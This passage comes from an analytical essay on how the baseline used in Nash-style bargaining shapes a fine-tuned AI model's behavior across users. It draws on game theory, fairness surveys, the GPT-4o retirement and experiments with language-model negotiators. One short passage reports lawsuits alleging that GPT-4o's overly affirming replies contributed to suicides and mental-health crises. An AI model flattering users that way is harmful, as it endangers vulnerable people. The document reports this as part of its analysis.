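This is a weighted sum of rewards in which user i's weight is one divided by the distance from that user's worst outcome, so a point of reward counts least for the users with the most to lose. For example, a user whose worst outcome is 1,000 points away gets a tenth of the weight of a user whose worst outcome is 100 points away.

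The sum also does little to favor compromises. The Nash rule normally shifts weight toward whoever is doing badly, but when the serious options are all far above a user's worst outcome, that user can get the worst of those options instead of the best without their weight changing much. Sprumont presents the Nash product as an alternative to the rescaled sum, but the two give almost the same result if the serious options are all near the top of everyone's range.

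Scale invariance doesn't prevent this, because a user's influence depends on how large the differences among serious options are compared with their distance from the user's worst option. Someone who mildly prefers B to A but is horrified by a third response will have little influence over the choice between A and B, whatever units their reward model uses.

A defender could say that this user has already received most of what they care about, because the model avoids the horrifying response. That would be a fair description of a negotiation whose failure might produce that response, since the horrified user would give up a lot to get a deal. In a simulated bargain, though, no one is proposing the response and the developer would never release a model that gave it, so the user concedes on A and B in exchange for protection from something that wasn't going to happen.

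Moderate scores can produce the same effect. In the earlier example, 60 users prefer formal answers and 40 prefer casual ones. If a rude reply is added to the list, and the 60 score it at −1 and the 40 at −c, with c at least 0, the Nash rule never chooses the rude reply and gives formal answers with probability 0.2 + 0.6c, up to a maximum of 1. When both groups dislike rudeness equally, 80% of answers are formal, as with a shared baseline of −1. If the 40 dislike it half as much as the 60 do, they get casual answers half the time. If they dislike it a third more, they never get casual answers.

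### Two reversals

Suppose we add a response D to the list in the running example, and user 1 scores it at −2 and user 2 at −12. Both users prefer A and B to D, so no efficient policy would use D. Adding it still lowers user 2's minimum from −4 to −12, while user 1's stays at −2.

The earlier formula for the probability of A, 1/2 + (d_1 − d_2)/8, now gives 1.75. A probability can't exceed 1, so the Nash rule always chooses A. At A, user 1 is 6 points above the minimum and user 2 is 12 points above, so the rule values a point for user 1 twice as much as a point for user 2. Moving toward B would transfer reward from user 1 to user 2 one for one, so the rule stays at A.

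The table shows what happens with milder versions of D.

| User 2's score for D | User 2's baseline | Probability of A, Nash | User 2's reward, Nash | Probability of A, Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D not on the list | −4 | 0.750 | 1.00 | 0.571 |
| −5 | −5 | 0.875 | 0.50 | 0.600 |
| −6 | −6 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.625 |
| −12 | −12 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.727 |

Adding a response that user 2 finds only 2 points worse than C is enough to remove B entirely. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule moves in the same direction, but more slowly. Independence of Harmless Expansions does not prevent this, because D is worse for user 2 than anything previously on the list. The guarantee of getting at least halfway from worst to best still holds, but adding D lowers user 2's halfway point from 0 to −4 points.

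This seems hard to justify as fair. Neither user's view of A and B has changed, yet user 2 loses all chance of getting B because of how strongly they dislike something that neither user would choose.

An example from an online forum discussion of bargaining between worldviews shows the same problem on a larger scale. Under one worldview, everyone's suffering matters in proportion to its amount, while under the other, what happens locally matters most. Compared with the status quo, one option is worth 2 points under the first worldview and 10 under the second, and another option is worth 4 and 6. The Nash rule picks the second option because its product is 24, compared with 20 for the first.

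We can also measure gains from each worldview's worst possible outcome. For the first worldview, that is immense suffering, 10,000 points below the status quo. Distant suffering matters little under the second worldview, so its worst outcome is only 2 points below. The gains become 10,002 and 12 for the first option, and 10,004 and 8 for the second. The products are about 120,000 and 80,000, so the first option wins.

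For the first worldview, the second option is still twice as large an improvement over the status quo as the first option. Measured from the worst case, however, the first worldview's gain is just 0.02% larger under the second option, while the second worldview's gain is a third smaller. The worldview that cares most about avoiding catastrophe therefore has almost no influence over any choice that doesn't involve one. A catastrophe far milder than 10,000 points is enough to reverse the choice. With the second worldview's minimum fixed, the two options tie when the first worldview's minimum is 2 points below the status quo, and any lower minimum reverses the choice.

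### Limiting the list or asking what is acceptable

The developer can keep the minimums from falling very far by counting only responses that the model might seriously give, which would exclude D. But the developer then has to decide which responses count as serious, and that decision can matter as much as the choice of baseline. In the example, removing D brings the probability of A back to 0.75, and removing C as well brings it to 0.5.

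Keeping only efficient responses, as with the nadir mentioned earlier, is a way to shorten the list that still depends only on preferences. It excludes both C and D here. With millions of users it would exclude much less, because a response stays on the list if even one person prefers it to the alternatives.

Moulin gives an example that suggests a narrower list. Ann and Bob share a retail outlet that they can set up in three ways. The first brings Ann $60,000 in sales and Bob $80,000, the second $50,000 and $110,000, and the third $30,000 and $150,000. Moulin sets the zeros at $30,000 for Ann and $80,000 for Bob, since each is sure of that much even if the other gets their favorite setup. The Nash rule then uses the second setup seven-eighths of the time and the third one-eighth.

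Those zeros are also the lowest sales possible in the example, but the two definitions would give different baselines if Ann and Bob could leave the outlet empty. The worst outcome would then fall to zero sales for both, and the Nash rule would always use the second setup. What each gets after conceding to the other wouldn't change, because an empty outlet is nobody's favorite. In the running example, conceding gives each user a score of 0, so using the conceding scores as the baseline leads to an even split with or without C and D.

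With many users, the natural extension is to set each user's baseline to their lowest score for any other user's favorite response. Responses that are nobody's favorite then can't affect the baseline, no matter how many are added to the list. But a single user whose favorite is D would lower user 2's baseline back to −12.

The other reply redefines the minimum as the worst outcome a person would find acceptable, which Moulin distinguishes from the worst *feasible* outcome. If the person can walk away, an arbitrator must not go below this limit. For a user of an AI model, the limit might be the average quality below which they would stop using it. If D is below user 2's limit, it makes no difference whether user 2 scores it at −12 or −1,200. If both users have a limit of −1, the Nash rule splits evenly between A and B.

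Measuring from an acceptable level also reverses the effect of being hard to please. Under the worst-outcome baseline, a user who intensely dislikes bad responses gets less because their baseline is lower. If user 2 instead refuses to accept less than 1 point on average, while user 1's limit stays at −1, the probability of A falls to 25%. This seems closer to how people expect strong objections to work, although it also gives users a reason to be demanding.

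This baseline lacks much of what made the worst outcome attractive. Comparisons between responses don't reveal a user's limit, so the developer has to ask about it separately or infer it from who leaves. The limits may also be incompatible. If user 1 insists on 2.5 points and user 2 on 2, no policy satisfies both, because every efficient policy in the running example has a total of 4. A user's limit also depends on their alternatives as well as their taste in responses, since someone with a good alternative can leave sooner than someone without one.

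## The case for measuring from the status quo

The least a user will accept depends on what else is available. For most users, that is the model they already have, which the status quo baseline takes as its starting point.

The deployed model and the reference policy are the same only when the developer fine-tunes the model that people already use. If the developer trains a new model from scratch, fine-tuning starts from a checkpoint that nobody outside the company has used, while the public still uses the previous release. In the running example, user 1 gets a reward of −0.2 from the reference policy but 3 from the deployed model. A new policy that gave user 1 a reward of 2 would be a large improvement on the reference policy, but user 1 would only notice that the model had become worse.

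### What happens without agreement

For a model with many users, failure to agree could mean that the old model stays in service, nobody gets a model, or the developer decides alone.

Suppose user 1 would score having no model at −1, while user 2, who relies on it more, would score that at −3. Suppose also that the developer, left to itself, would release a model that gives A 20% of the time, B 60% and C 20%. The Nash rule then gives these results:

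| Without agreement | Baselines of users 1 and 2 | Probability of A | Rewards of users 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployed model stays | 3 and 0 | 0.875 | 3.50 and 0.50 |
| Nobody gets a model | −1 and −3 | 0.750 | 3.00 and 1.00 |
| The developer decides alone | 0.4 and 1.6 | 0.350 | 1.40 and 2.60 |

In the second row, user 2 gets less because they need the model more. The "no model" baseline is also hard to estimate, since it isn't a response and ordinary comparisons don't include it. The third row's baseline is probably the most realistic, because users can rarely stop a release. But with that baseline, the developer can shift the bargain by changing what it says it would otherwise do.

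Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list "doing nothing" as one of the fallbacks for their bargain between moral theories. The phrase has a clearer meaning for a developer, who can cancel the release and leave the current model running. The status quo is therefore the closest of the four baselines to what would happen if talks broke down, at least while the developer is willing to pay for the old model.

Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, distinguish three ways that real negotiations can fail to produce agreement: one side leaves for its best opportunity elsewhere, an outside event ends the talks, or the talks go on forever. For a user, these would correspond to switching to a competitor, losing the product for an unrelated reason, and continuing to use the current model while the argument goes on. The same user can value each of these outcomes differently.

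Users may not share a status quo either. Suppose the developer runs two models, and user 2's model gives A 10% of the time, B 80% and C 10%. User 2 now gets 2.8 points and user 1 still gets 3, for a total of 5.8. No single policy can give them more than 4 in total. If the developer wants to replace both models with one, it can't keep both users at their present level, so no bargain can be calculated from the status quo.

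### Plans and consent

The strongest argument for measuring from the status quo is that people plan around the model they have. They write prompts that suit its behavior, build software on top of it, and learn which of its answers to double-check. A new model can give better answers on average and still disrupt some of this work. Comparisons between pairs of responses may miss this disruption, because an annotator who picks the better of two answers doesn't have to redo the work.

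A simulated bargain is appealing partly because the developer can tell each user that they would have had reason to accept the result. When gains are measured from the uniform policy, the Nash rule gives user 1 a reward of 2.33, which is 1.67 points above that baseline. But user 1 gets 3 points today, and so would have had reason to refuse. The developer could get user 1 to agree by threatening to withdraw the current model, but that agreement wouldn't mean much, because 2.33 looks attractive only under the threat.

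Measuring from the deployed model avoids this. It also lets the developer promise that no user will end up worse off on average. Measuring from the reference policy allows a similar promise, but users are more likely to care about this one because it concerns a model they know.

Both arguments have limits. Someone who signs up next year has made no plans around today's model, and the disruption from a change fades as people adjust. More importantly, the arguments are reasons to give user 1 at least 3 points, but they aren't reasons to go above 3 to the 3.5 that the Nash rule gives when the status quo is the baseline.

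### What people feel entitled to

There is good evidence that people treat existing terms as something they are owed. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, asked residents of Toronto and Vancouver by telephone to judge hypothetical business decisions. In one, a photocopying shop pays its only employee $9 an hour. Unemployment rises, and other shops hire people for similar work at $7. 83% of respondents called it unfair for the owner to cut the employee's wage to $7, but only 27% of a separate group called it unfair to hire a replacement at $7 after the employee had left.

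The job and the new wage are the same in both versions, so respondents seem to have thought that only the person already earning the higher wage was entitled to it. Kahneman and colleagues call the earlier terms a "reference transaction". If people think about AI models the same way, they may object when an existing user loses a model but not believe that a new user has any claim to it.

The entitlement doesn't always carry over when an employer changes business. In another question, a house painter who paid two assistants $9 an hour switched to landscaping, where the going wage was lower, and cut their pay to $7. Most respondents (63%) found the cut acceptable. The firm's finances also matter, since 77% objected to a 5% wage cut by a profitable company, but only 32% objected when the company was losing money. So even people who believe strongly in existing terms might let a developer withdraw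 a model that had become too expensive to run.

The latest price or wage serves as the reference unless its terms were explicitly temporary, which suggests that developers could weaken the feeling of entitlement by announcing in advance when each model will end. When a factory's cost of making a table fell by $20 and it left the price unchanged, 53% of respondents found that acceptable. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that a firm may not raise its profit by imposing a loss on its customers or workers, but has no clear duty to share new gains with them. That fits using the status quo as a floor better than using it as a baseline, because a baseline also determines how the rule divides the improvements.

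Users of AI models reacted in much the same way in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. So many paying customers asked for GPT-4o back that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers.

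OpenAI (2026) gave its own account in a statement on January 29, 2026. Some subscribers had said that they needed more time to move important uses, such as generating creative ideas, to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The company said this feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it now offered controls for qualities such as warmth and enthusiasm. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. (If that figure counts people without a subscription, the share among those who could choose it was higher.)

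Some users didn't accept this and tried to recreate the model, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Developers could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but the company planned to shut down the model's earliest version on October 23. One campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish the retired model's weights, so that people could keep it without the company having to run it.

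The subscribers' two complaints support different remedies. Needing time to adjust is a reason for delay, while preferring GPT-4o's style is an ordinary preference that a per-user reward model should capture whichever baseline the developer picks. OpenAI also didn't have to find one policy for everyone, because it could run both models for a while. Subscribers can cancel, so their leverage may explain the quick reversal as much as the merits of their claim do.

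Neither the survey nor the protests show that the entitlement is justified. Kahneman and colleagues explicitly claim no normative status for the rules they found. They write that a reference transaction guides judgments "because it is normal, not necessarily because it is just", and that terms people first see as unfair can become the reference in time. Users' attachment to GPT-4o is also weak evidence that they ought to keep the model if that attachment comes partly from flattery. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, mentions eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming replies contributed to suicides and mental health crises.

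### Frozen bargains

The main objection to the status quo baseline is that it gives anyone who likes the current model something close to a veto. Suppose the deployed model gives A 95% of the time and B 5%, and never gives C. User 1 gets 3.8 points and user 2 gets 0.2. That adds up to 4, the most any policy can deliver, so no change helps both users and the model stays as it is.

If the current policy wastes only a little, bargaining from it changes little. Suppose the deployed model gives A 94% of the time, B 5% and C 1%. The baselines are then 3.74 for user 1 and 0.16 for user 2, which leaves 0.1 points to share. The Nash rule removes C and gives each user 0.05 more points, which raises user 2's chance of getting B from 5% to 5.25%.

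Even if 98 more people with user 2's tastes joined, user 1 alone would still hold the model at 95% A in the first case, whereas a majority vote would replace A with B immediately. Someone who thinks the present arrangement is unfair will find this hard to accept, since the baseline protects user 1 only because the last model happened to suit them.

New capabilities can let both users gain by moving away from the status quo. Suppose a new model's answers are better, so user 1 scores A at 8 and user 2 scores B at 8, while each still scores the other's favorite at 0. Efficient policies now give the users 8 points in total, twice as many as before. Starting from 3.8 and 0.2, the Nash rule gives each user 2 more points, and the probability of A falls from 95% to 72.5%. User 1's initial advantage matters less when there is more to share, but it doesn't disappear. Trades across prompts can also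 benefit both users, as in the earlier two-prompt example, unless the deployed model's behavior already reflects those trades.

The same difficulty has also come up in simulated bargains. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, built the Moral Parliament, a tool in which delegates for different moral worldviews divide a charitable budget among projects. It can allocate the budget by Nash bargaining, among other methods. In an online discussion of *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (John, 2025), a member of the team reported that the results were very sensitive to the choice of fallback, and that true bargains could be rare under plausible fallbacks.

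The team had first let each worldview spend its own share of the budget if there was no agreement. Most worldviews had a project that suited them well, so they usually preferred spending their share on it to any compromise. If two worldviews with equal budgets pool their money, the shared project gets twice what either could have spent on its favorite. Without diminishing returns, each gains only if it thinks the shared project is more than half as good as its favorite, and few projects meet that condition when the worldviews care about different things. In the published results, Rethink Priorities found that Nash bargaining behaved very similarly to a method in which each worldview spends its own share.

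Moving the fallback to some neutral zero made compromises possible, but many of the bargainers would then have preferred their share of the money. The team member also pointed out that other fallbacks cause problems whenever someone is happy with them. If the fallback is "no future at all", it is hard to bargain with people who think it wrong to bring anyone into existence. If it is "more of the same", someone may like it enough to oppose any large change. All this is a practitioner's impression, not a measured frequency. Money is also easier to divide than a policy. The closest equivalent to "everyone spends their own share" would be a personalized model for each user, and if that were the fallback, a single shared model would have little to offer.

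### Missed agreements

A bargain can also fail when a better deal is available. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had language models represent three groups, each told to get the best payoff for its group. One representative chose the final offer, and all three voted on it. If the offer failed, each group got its fallback payoff.

In the first set of games, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played every role. In 12 of the games, the groups' interests conflicted, but exactly one of the eight plans would have left every group better off. Each of these games ran twice under each voting rule, once with the representatives' messages shown and once without. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and each left a group below its fallback. Under unanimity, two offers passed, both of which benefited everyone, and in the other 22 cases all three groups got the fallback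 even though a better plan was available.

The unanimity veto raised the payoff of the worst-off group by about 5 points on a 100-point scale across all 18 games, including six where interests were aligned, but it did not get the representatives to find the deal.

Ali then ran games with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, in which plans needed unanimous approval. In one game, the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points to the three representatives. The second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The first, who controlled the offer, instead proposed one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second voted against it, so everyone got the fallback.

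This was typical of the final 60 games, in which the representative who stood to lose always asked for a plan that would benefit all three groups. Each game had two versions, and in 83 of the 120 the proposer made an offer that would have harmed that representative's group. The representative vetoed all 83. The other 37 offers benefited everyone, and all of them passed. Just showing the proposer how many groups would gain under each plan raised the number of agreements from 6 to 31 out of 60.

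This kind of failure is avoidable in a simulated bargain, where a developer calculates the outcome and nobody has to make an offer. In the example above, the gains from the requested plan are 10, 16 and 18, with a product of 2,880. The only other plan that benefits everyone pays 57, 47 and 50, and its product is 640. If the Nash rule has to choose a single plan, it picks the one the second representative asked for. Calculation can find a missed agreement, then, but it can't create one when the status quo is already efficient. (In Ali's games the payoffs were known and the same model played every representative, so real users and real delegates could behave quite differently.)

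### The status quo as a floor

The usual reply to the veto objection, which comes from economists' work on actual negotiations, is that the rule doesn't have to measure gains starting from the fallback. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, study bargainers who take turns making offers. In one model they want to settle because they lose by waiting, and in the other because the talks might break down. Both models lead to the Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes very small, but the appropriate disagreement point depends on the source of that pressure.

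An outside offer affects a bargain only if it beats what the person would get by staying. Suppose two equally patient people are dividing $100, and the first could leave and get $30 elsewhere. If that $30 is the first person's baseline, the Nash rule gives them $65, which is the $30 plus half of the remaining $70. But if the two would otherwise split the money evenly, the threat to leave is empty, because nobody gives up $50 for $30, and the first person still gets $50.

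If the outside offer were $60, the second person would have to match it, so the first person would get $60 and the second $40. The baseline method would instead give them $80 and $20. The outside offer has no effect unless the bargain would otherwise give its holder less, in which case the holder gets exactly the amount of the offer. The 1989 paper states this principle generally and adds that there is no agreement if both sides could do better elsewhere.

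*An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) tested both predictions on people who were bargaining and found that the floor did well compared with the conventional approach of treating the outside option as the disagreement payoff. The result depends on the rules of the negotiation. In the version above, a person can leave only after refusing an offer from the other side. If people can instead leave as soon as the other side refuses their offer, several outcomes become possible, including some in which the threat to leave works. The 1989 paper also reports that Harsanyi and Selten reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options, although from a model that isn't strictly comparable.

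In the running example, a floor makes a substantial difference:

| How the developer uses the status quo | Probability of A | Rewards of users 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it and measures from the uniform policy | 0.583 | 2.33 and 1.67 |
| As a floor, measuring from the uniform policy | 0.750 | 3.00 and 1.00 |
| As the baseline | 0.875 | 3.50 and 0.50 |

With the uniform policy as the disagreement point and no floor, the Nash rule would give user 1 only 2.33 points. The floor requires 3, and the product of gains falls as the probability of A moves further above 0.583, so the rule gives user 1 exactly 3. User 2 gets 1 point, twice as much as when the status quo is the baseline. The difference comes from how each method divides the one point that the deployed model wastes by sometimes giving C. The floor gives all of it to user 2, while using the status quo as the baseline splits it evenly.

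However, the deployed model isn't clearly an outside option in the economic theory. A bargainer gets an outside option only by leaving the negotiation. Users keep the deployed model while the talks continue, so it is more like the income each side receives during a strike, which Binmore and colleagues use as the disagreement point in a wage dispute. By this reasoning, the deployed model should be the baseline, and a competitor's model would be the floor. If the developer can switch off the old model during the dispute, the strike analogy no longer fits.

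The theory is also about what rational negotiators will do. According to the 1989 paper, it has only peripheral relevance to what a just agreement is or how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute, and a developer running a simulated bargain is much closer to an arbiter than to a negotiator. So the case for a floor has to rest on the earlier arguments about plans, consent and felt entitlement. Those are mostly objections to making people worse off, so they support user 1's claim to 3 points but don't settle how to divide any improvement. Wojtowicz and colleagues' floors on individual welfare have the same structure.

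A floor also can't resolve a deadlock. If the deployed model gives A 95% of the time and B 5%, the floors are 3.8 and 0.2. Only the current policy satisfies both, so the developer can't change it without letting someone fall below their floor.

One option is to reduce the protection over time. User 1 is currently 3.13 points above the uniform policy. Suppose the first new release has to preserve at least 90% of each user's original gain, the second 90% of that, and so on. The probability of A can then fall from 95% to 87% at the first release. By the sixth, the floor no longer affects the result, which settles at 58%. A shrinking floor doesn't guarantee that nobody will ever lose, but it suits a claim that users need time to adjust. OpenAI did a cruder version of this with GPT-4o, giving full access for about six months after restoring the model and then removing it from ChatGPT.

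## Should a better fallback earn a user more?

Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, a user never does worse when their own fallback, meaning their entry in the disagreement point, improves. In a real negotiation, people with good alternatives can hold out for more, so nobody has to justify this advantage. A developer who simulates a negotiation could leave the advantage out, and so has to justify including it.

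A user's bargaining position can be strong because they have a good alternative, because they can hurt the others, or just because they mind a breakdown less than the others do. Most people would probably treat these cases differently, but a bargaining rule uses only the numbers in d, not the reasons for them.

### Threats chosen before bargaining

Nash's original theory took the disagreement point as given. In his 1953 paper *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash let the two sides choose it. Each side first commits to a threat, meaning what it will do if the talks fail. The two threats together fix the disagreement point, and the sides bargain from there. Each side picks its threat for its effect on the final agreement, and neither carries out its threat if they agree.

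The threats have to be binding. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) defines cooperative games as those in which players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. A threat that would also hurt the player making it is hard to believe unless that player is bound to carry it out.

In the running example, each point of reward that one user gains is a point the other loses. The Nash rule sets the probability of A at 1/2 + (d_1 − d_2)/8, so threats affect the outcome only through the difference d_1 − d_2. User 1 wants to raise this difference and user 2 wants to lower it, so choosing threats is a zero-sum game.

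Suppose user 1 can commit to an act that, if bargaining fails, would cost user 1 one point and user 2 three points. The difference rises by 2, so the probability of A rises by 0.25, and user 1 gains one point of reward without carrying out the threat. In the table, the starting fallback is the uniform policy, and user 2 has a matching threat that would cost user 2 one point and user 1 three.

| Who threatens | Baselines of users 1 and 2 | Probability of A | Rewards of users 1 and 2 |
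|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.67 and 0 | 0.583 | 2.33 and 1.67 |
| User 1 | −0.33 and −3 | 0.833 | 3.33 and 0.67 |
| User 2 | −2.33 and −1 | 0.333 | 1.33 and 2.67 |
| Both | −3.33 and −4 | 0.583 | 2.33 and 1.67 |

Each user does better by threatening, whatever the other does. When both threaten, the effects cancel and the model behaves as if neither had, but each user would lose 4 more points if bargaining broke down. A threat backfires when it would take more points from the user making it than from the other user.

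Threats can also look like ordinary competition. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives the example of two hot-dog vendors who choose each day between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. One earns $3 per customer and the other $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. If both go to the beach, they earn $300 and $100. They would earn the most in total, $680, if the $3 vendor went to the beach and the $1 vendor went to the airport.

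If the vendors can pay each other, each vendor's best threat is to go to the beach. That leaves $280 to gain from cooperating, and splitting this gain equally gives them totals of $440 and $240. The $3 vendor takes the beach and pays the other $160 a day to stay away.

If the vendors can't pay each other, they can only take turns at the beach, and each dollar the $1 vendor gives up gains the other three. The $3 vendor then gains from a threat if carrying it out would cost the rival more than a third of what it would cost the $3 vendor. In general, the Nash rule weights the harm to each side by the rate at which the bargainers can trade utility, and the plain difference d_1 − d_2 is a special case.

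Kalai and Kalai show that when side payments are possible, the main bargaining theories agree on a single value for every such game. They derive it from five axioms, one of which is that giving a player another strategy can't lower that player's value. They find it natural for an arbiter to reward people for revealing more options, because this maximizes the total payoff. That is a good reason for the axiom when the new option raises the total, but the axiom also covers options that are useful only for hurting the other side.

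### Baselines computed as an equilibrium

The 2026 optimizer mentioned earlier, *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA*, also gets its baseline from a contest, but one without threats. In the first phase, it divides a network's parameters into blocks, one per objective, and adjusts each block to lower only that objective's loss, until no change to a single block would lower its own loss further. This point is a Nash equilibrium, which is a separate idea from Nash's bargaining rule. It is often inefficient, so the bargain in the second phase can often improve on it.

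In the main test, a network approximated the solution of an equation from fluid dynamics, and the three objectives were its errors on the left, center and right of the region. The method beat several established ways of training on multiple objectives. It has two practical weaknesses as a bargain. The first phase stops when the relevant gradients are small, which doesn't prove that it has reached a stable equilibrium. The second phase replaces each gain with a smooth quantity that stays positive even when the true gain is negative, so the method doesn't guarantee that every objective improves.

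To use this approach for users, a developer would have to decide what each user controls. In the network, each objective had its own block of parameters, but no user owns part of a language model. If each user controlled half of the answers, user 1 would answer A and user 2 would answer B, and each would get 2 points. This is the same result as the random dictator, and it leaves nothing to bargain over. If user 1 controlled three-quarters of the answers, the answer would be A three-quarters of the time. Dividing up control therefore settles the outcome before any bargaining starts.

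An equilibrium baseline leaves out threats, though. Suppose the list includes response D from the earlier example, which user 1 scores at −2 and user 2 at −12. If each user controls half the answers, neither would choose D for its own sake, so the equilibrium stays at 2 points each. In Nash's 1953 game, user 1 would threaten to choose D for their half. Carrying out that threat would lower user 1's score by three points and user 2's by six, so the baselines would fall to −1 and −4. The bargain would then give A 87.5% of the time instead of 50%, because user 1 could threaten a response that neither user wants.

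### The trumpeter and the pianist

Soon after Nash's paper, moral philosophers were asking whether an arbitrator should honor such advantages. In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, Braithwaite (1955) considers two neighbors, a jazz trumpeter named Matthew and a classical pianist named Luke, who disturb each other when they play and want a fair way to divide the evenings.

Suppes (1958), in a review of the book, explains the method, which builds on earlier work by Howard Raiffa. The arbitrator works out how far each musician could push the other's payoff down relative to his own, treating this as a zero-sum game, and then finds the best outcome for both that preserves the resulting relative advantage. This requires a common unit for the two men's preferences. Braithwaite gets one by assuming that each man would gain the same amount by switching from the strategy that best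 protects himself to the one that most limits his neighbor's payoff, while the neighbor keeps to his own protective strategy. Suppes doubts this step because Braithwaite defends it almost entirely on geometrical grounds, which the musicians might not care about.

Matthew gets 26 evenings for every 17 that Luke gets, or about 60% of the total. He gets more because Luke would suffer more if they failed to agree and both played. Matthew prefers both playing at once to silence, while Luke prefers silence.

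Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, objects to this in a footnote. In his version, Matthew is a drummer who doesn't care whether anyone else is playing, and Luke is a violinist who plays sonatas. On Braithwaite's analysis, it would then be fair for Matthew to play whenever he liked. "To each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness," Rawls writes. He objects to taking people's preferences and relative positions as given and expecting a fair result, not to game theory as mathematics or as an account of how amoral egoists behave.

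Matthew's advantage doesn't come from wealth, strength or the ability to leave. It comes entirely from what the two men like. This matters for the worst-outcome baseline, whose main attraction is that it depends on preferences alone. In the running example, response C is the equivalent of both musicians playing at once, and user 1 does better in the bargain because user 2 dislikes C more. Keeping the developer's and the users' real power out of the calculation doesn't keep out threat advantage, because minding a bad outcome less is an advantage too. (The uniform policy has the same fault in a milder form, since one of its three responses is C.)

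Rawls instead has people agree on principles for judging complaints before they know what their own complaints will be. The principles bind them in later cases, so nobody can tailor a principle to their present circumstances. Rawls compares the resulting caution to that of a person designing a practice in which their enemy would assign them their place.

Under Rawls's test, an enemy would make you whichever user gets fewer points. In the running example, that is user 2 under the uniform policy (1.67 points), the worst-outcome baseline (1.00) and the status quo (0.50), and user 1 under the reference policy (1.30). By this test the uniform policy is the best of the four baselines and the status quo is the worst. This ranking is specific to the example, and it relies on comparing the two users' points directly, which the Nash rule was meant to make unnecessary.

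A more robust lesson is that the developer should commit to a baseline before knowing whom it favors, and keep it for later models. Developers who try several baselines and keep the result they like are doing what Rawls's procedure is meant to prevent.

In his later work, Rawls measures mutual advantage against an equal division of income and wealth, as Otsuka (2025) discusses in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*. He contrasts this with measuring gains from people's present holdings in a society where luck has made property very unequal. By analogy, neither the reference policy nor the status quo would be an acceptable baseline if it inherited unfair advantages. An equal division of a model's behavior is less clear. Equal rewards need comparable units, and equal control leads to the random dictator, so it is easier to rule out baselines by this analogy than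 to choose one.

### Starting from unequal power

The economist James Buchanan thought that assuming equality made a theory of agreement fragile, because people aren't in fact equal. *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), tries to do without that assumption. It imagines two people on an island without law, who each spend effort on producing food, guarding it and stealing it. Eventually they reach a point where neither would gain by changing course alone. Buchanan calls this the natural distribution, a term from Winston Bush.

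Their bargaining starts from this state of guarding and stealing, and both people could gain by agreeing to do less of each. Buchanan gives no prior standing to any other starting point, including one in which people keep whatever they produce. If one person is much stronger, the agreement may amount to slavery, in which the weaker works for the stronger in exchange for something above bare subsistence. Buchanan aims to explain how law could arise among self-interested and unequal people, not to show that such a contract would be just.

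For an AI model, the closest thing to a natural distribution is probably the policy the developer would release without consulting anyone. Bargaining from that policy gave A 35% of the time in the earlier example. Calling that result fair requires a further argument, because Buchanan's theory only describes what people might accept.

David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), also derives principles from bargaining among self-interested people, but his proviso forbids them to better their own position by making someone else worse off than that person would have been in their absence. Bargaining starts from what people have after such gains are removed, which includes the benefit of their own talents and effort. For two people, Gauthier's bargaining rule gives the same result as Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

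Applied to users, the proviso would cancel user 1's threat, which would lower user 1's reward by one point and user 2's by three, because the threat would leave user 2 worse off than if user 1 didn't exist. Users would still be able to leave. It is hard to work out what each user would have if the others were absent. A developer with only one customer might tune the model to that customer, for a reward of 4, and no shared policy can give both users 4. But a developer with one customer might be able to afford only a cheaper model. If the cheaper model were worth 1.5 to user 1 and 0.5 to user 2, then under the Nash rule the model would give A 62.5% of the time.

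The proviso may also permit the developer's most powerful threat, which is to withdraw the model. Withdrawal would leave users about where they would have been if the developer had never existed, except those who built their work around the model. A baseline of no model would then be legitimate, even though it penalizes the user who needs the model more.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) combines parts of these views. Under this proposal, AI systems would approximate the agreements that the people affected would reach. Each party must expect to do better than they would with their best outside option, and the agreement must be free of deception, manipulation and coercion. The formal version of this ideal maximizes the product of the parties' gains over a "non-cooperative baseline". The paper doesn't settle what that baseline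 is. People who aren't cooperating may coerce each other, so the developer would have to exclude coercion from the baseline to keep it out of the agreement.

### What each baseline takes for granted

None of these philosophers wrote about the four baselines, so the last column of the table is an application of their views.

| Baseline | What it treats as an entitlement | Whose power it recognizes | Closest view |
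|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | The reward a user would get if fine-tuning stopped | People whose text and earlier feedback shaped the model, and annotators who could refuse to give more | Buchanan, if fine-tuning required everyone's agreement |
| Uniform policy | An equal chance for every response on the list | Whoever writes the list | Rawls, if the list is impartial |
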